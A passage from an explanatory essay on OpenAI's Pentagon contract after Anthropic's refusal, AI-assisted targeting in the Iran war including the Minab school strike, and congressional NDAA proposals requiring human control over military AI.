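Most of what OpenAI gained is in the last three rows, which describe how it delivers the product. Those safeguards depend on OpenAI rather than on how the Pentagon interprets a phrase. OpenAI has "full discretion" over the safety stack, so it can loosen the filters as well as tighten them, and a large customer may ask it to loosen them.

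### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI said that, as with any contract, it could end this one if the government broke the terms, and that it did not expect that to happen. A threat to leave was less believable than it would have been a week earlier, because the Pentagon had just shown what it might do to a supplier that refused its terms. Tightening a filter was probably less risky for OpenAI than ending the contract.

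The government might also change the rules instead of breaking them. OpenAI argued that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so loosening the rules later would not loosen the contract. The published text supports this best for the testing requirement, which cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023. The weapons clause mentions only "Department policy", which a court could take to mean whatever policy is in force at the time. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. If the new version is looser, OpenAI and the Pentagon may disagree about which version applies.

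The Pentagon's acceptance of these terms is hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. Emil Michael told the court that an update to Claude might contain hidden changes, but OpenAI can also update its classifiers, on a system it operates itself. Judge Katsas later worried that a restricted model might shut down during an operation, and OpenAI's model has restrictions too.

The contract supports Judge Lin's view that the technical risk was not the main reason for punishing Anthropic. Officials could answer that OpenAI had earned more trust by accepting the principle that the law decides, which is consistent with their argument about elected government. But a filter that blocks a lawful request during an operation causes the same trouble whatever principle its supplier has accepted.

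### The other suppliers and their staff

Hegseth's January instruction applied to every contract for AI services, so Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, faced the same demand for lawful use. Google signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon in 2026. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer everyone the same terms it received, which could have helped both companies, but the contract wording was the weakest part of OpenAI's deal. To match the rest, a company would have to run its own models for the Pentagon and hire cleared staff to monitor them.

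Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but both companies still took on new Pentagon work that year. In 2018, Google's staff had made their own employer give up a contract. Supporting a rival's lawsuit is a weaker form of pressure because the employees were asking a judge to act, rather than their own managers.

### Maven, Claude and the school in Minab

When the war with Iran began on February 28, agencies that relied on Claude still had up to six months to stop using it. Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google had left, reportedly used Claude at the time. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

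That is more than one target every 87 seconds. At that pace, a rule that a person must decide may not be enough, because the person also needs time to check whether the information is right. The figure does not mean that anyone approved a strike in 87 seconds, since many people work at once and planners may have studied some of the targets for months.

One American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir has an interest in saying so, but the officials who spoke to reporters may also have had reasons to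 blame AI.

None of this establishes that Claude contributed to the strike, since a system can include a model without using it for a particular target. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

His answer is consistent with the testimony about the isolated system. Anthropic could not look up what officers had asked Claude and would have had to find out from the Pentagon or Palantir. Three months after the strike, the head of the company whose limits had caused a national dispute could not say whether its product had helped select a school as a target. Critics of the seat-at-the-table argument can cite this as a strong example of a company taking part in defense work without being able to see how its product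 is used.

Even full visibility into how the models were used might not have helped, because Anthropic's two limits did not cover this use. If Claude had summarized old intelligence about a building in Minab and an officer had then ordered the strike, neither limit would have been violated. The same is true of OpenAI's red lines. A classifier that looks for autonomous weapons is not designed to flag an officer's question about a building, and it cannot detect that a satellite image is years out of date.

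Heidy Khlaaf and her coauthors had warned about such errors in 2024, but the companies had put their firmest limits on weapons that act alone. A cleared engineer who saw officers relying too heavily on a model's summaries might still have warned the officers, and that possibility is the best argument for OpenAI's arrangement over Anthropic's. Montgomery McFate expected social scientists to give a brigade commander the same kind of help.

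### What the Senate committee would require

Congress had begun to pay attention before the dispute with Anthropic. According to Lawfare, the defense act for fiscal 2026 gave Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis. The bill for fiscal 2027 would go much further. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 on June 10.

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require the Pentagon to design and use its systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, so it could apply to software that recommends targets to people. It defines force as kinetic, which excludes cyberattacks.

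The committee took that phrase, but based most of its text on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The U.S. Senate (2026) draft that Coons published would require operators to keep the ability to switch off systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". This requirement closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principle that AI should be governable, but adds illegal behavior. Its return in a draft law is a small success for the outside experts who first proposed it, though members of Congress had to revive it.

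According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would also:

- require fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control, and enough monitoring data for operators to know when to use them;
- have the Pentagon's testing office check that systems work against enemies who adapt;
- forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

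The testing office may struggle to do this, because the Pentagon had asked to cut the office's budget by two thirds. The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the choice of targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have included.

The wording on conventional weapons is weaker than it sounds. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon's directive already uses nearly the same phrase. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to both armed services committees that the phrase has no definition and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote. The committee's bill would fix the second problem.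 To address the first, it lists features a system must have, such as a way to stop it, but a weapon could have all of them and still attack without anyone approving the target.

The bill would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That would protect foreign students there, whom OpenAI's contract may not cover. The Arms Control Association found the bill's surveillance provisions less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, so the Pentagon's lawyers would have more room to interpret them.

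### Exceptions and the House version

The Coons–Reed draft would have the defense secretary sort the systems it doesn't exempt by "the appropriate level of human judgment" each one needs to reduce the risk to troops and civilians. So the secretary would decide how much judgment is appropriate. The committee would also write the directive's review process into law. If the final act copies that process unchanged, it may also copy the exemptions for cyber weapons and some defensive systems, and the waiver for urgent needs.

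The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted more autonomous weapons as well as more rules for them. In its summary, the committee says the bill encourages the Pentagon "to adopt the future of warfare" by permitting a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Other sections listed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) concern competition in AI purchasing and alternative models on the Pentagon's AI platform. More competition could save money and make the Pentagon less dependent on one company. It would also make each supplier easier to replace, and so weaken any limits that suppliers themselves ask for.

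Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House Armed Services Committee provision on systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including software that develops targets or recommends attacks. The provision comes much closer to covering what Maven reportedly did in Iran than a rule about weapons that act alone would. But it would only require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines, and the Pentagon would decide what went into them.

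Each version seems incomplete without the other. The Senate committee's requirement to record the data and logic behind target selection would help investigators learn why a weapon or a model selected a school as a target. The House provision could make officers check how old their intelligence is before they act on a recommendation, if the Pentagon chose to put that requirement in writing. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) judged that important gaps remained in civilian protection.

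Unrelated disputes then complicated the bill's passage. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, after adding a disputed measure on voter eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on July 14, with 50 in favor and 46 against. Congress was still negotiating the bill on December 3, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers wanted Trump's approval for stricter controls on chip exports. Congress had not yet passed a final text, so none of these limits was law.

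### Did Anthropic's refusal achieve anything?

One reading is that Anthropic's refusal only moved the work to other suppliers. OpenAI took its place within hours, Google signed a contract, and the Pentagon got its "any lawful use" clause. Claude also stayed in use in the war, because the ban allowed time to replace it. On this reading, the same thing happened to Anthropic as to the anthropologists, except that Anthropic suffered much more for refusing.

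The other reading is that Anthropic's refusal led its rivals and Congress to adopt limits they would otherwise have skipped. OpenAI's announcement gives this some support. In it, OpenAI answers Anthropic's objections one by one and claims the same two red lines. Within three days of the break, OpenAI had also obtained a surveillance clause covering bought data, an area where Amodei had said existing law fell short. OpenAI probably would not have published contract wording, then strengthened it in public, if nobody had been arguing about the same terms that week.

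The Pentagon also needed a replacement, which gave OpenAI leverage. The APA had similar leverage in 2006, after the psychiatrists' refusal, but asked for nothing. OpenAI asked for more and got it on surveillance, but on weapons it settled for wording that left the decision with the Pentagon. So a refusal can help set a limit even when the agency finds a substitute, provided the substitute uses its leverage.

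OpenAI might have negotiated some of this anyway. It already had a usage policy and says it had been preparing safeguards for classified work. The public does not know what OpenAI asked for before February 27, or what the Pentagon refused.

The evidence about Congress is more mixed. Bloomberg Law's headline attributes the action in Congress to fears raised by Anthropic's dispute, and the timing fits, since Democrats introduced several bills within weeks of one another in the spring and early summer. But lawmakers from both parties had already sought the ban on AI nuclear launches in 2023. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) points to the growing use of AI in the wars in Iran and Ukraine. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) writes that Congress was already at odds with the Pentagon over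 the Iran war and the firing of senior officers, and was trying to check its power over policy in many areas.

Anthropic probably helped to put surveillance and autonomous weapons on the agenda, while the war gave members of Congress a reason to act that was unrelated to any company's contract. If Congress passes the limits, the Pentagon cannot avoid them by changing suppliers. Elected representatives would then have made the decision, as some officials said they should, though those officials may have wanted a different one.
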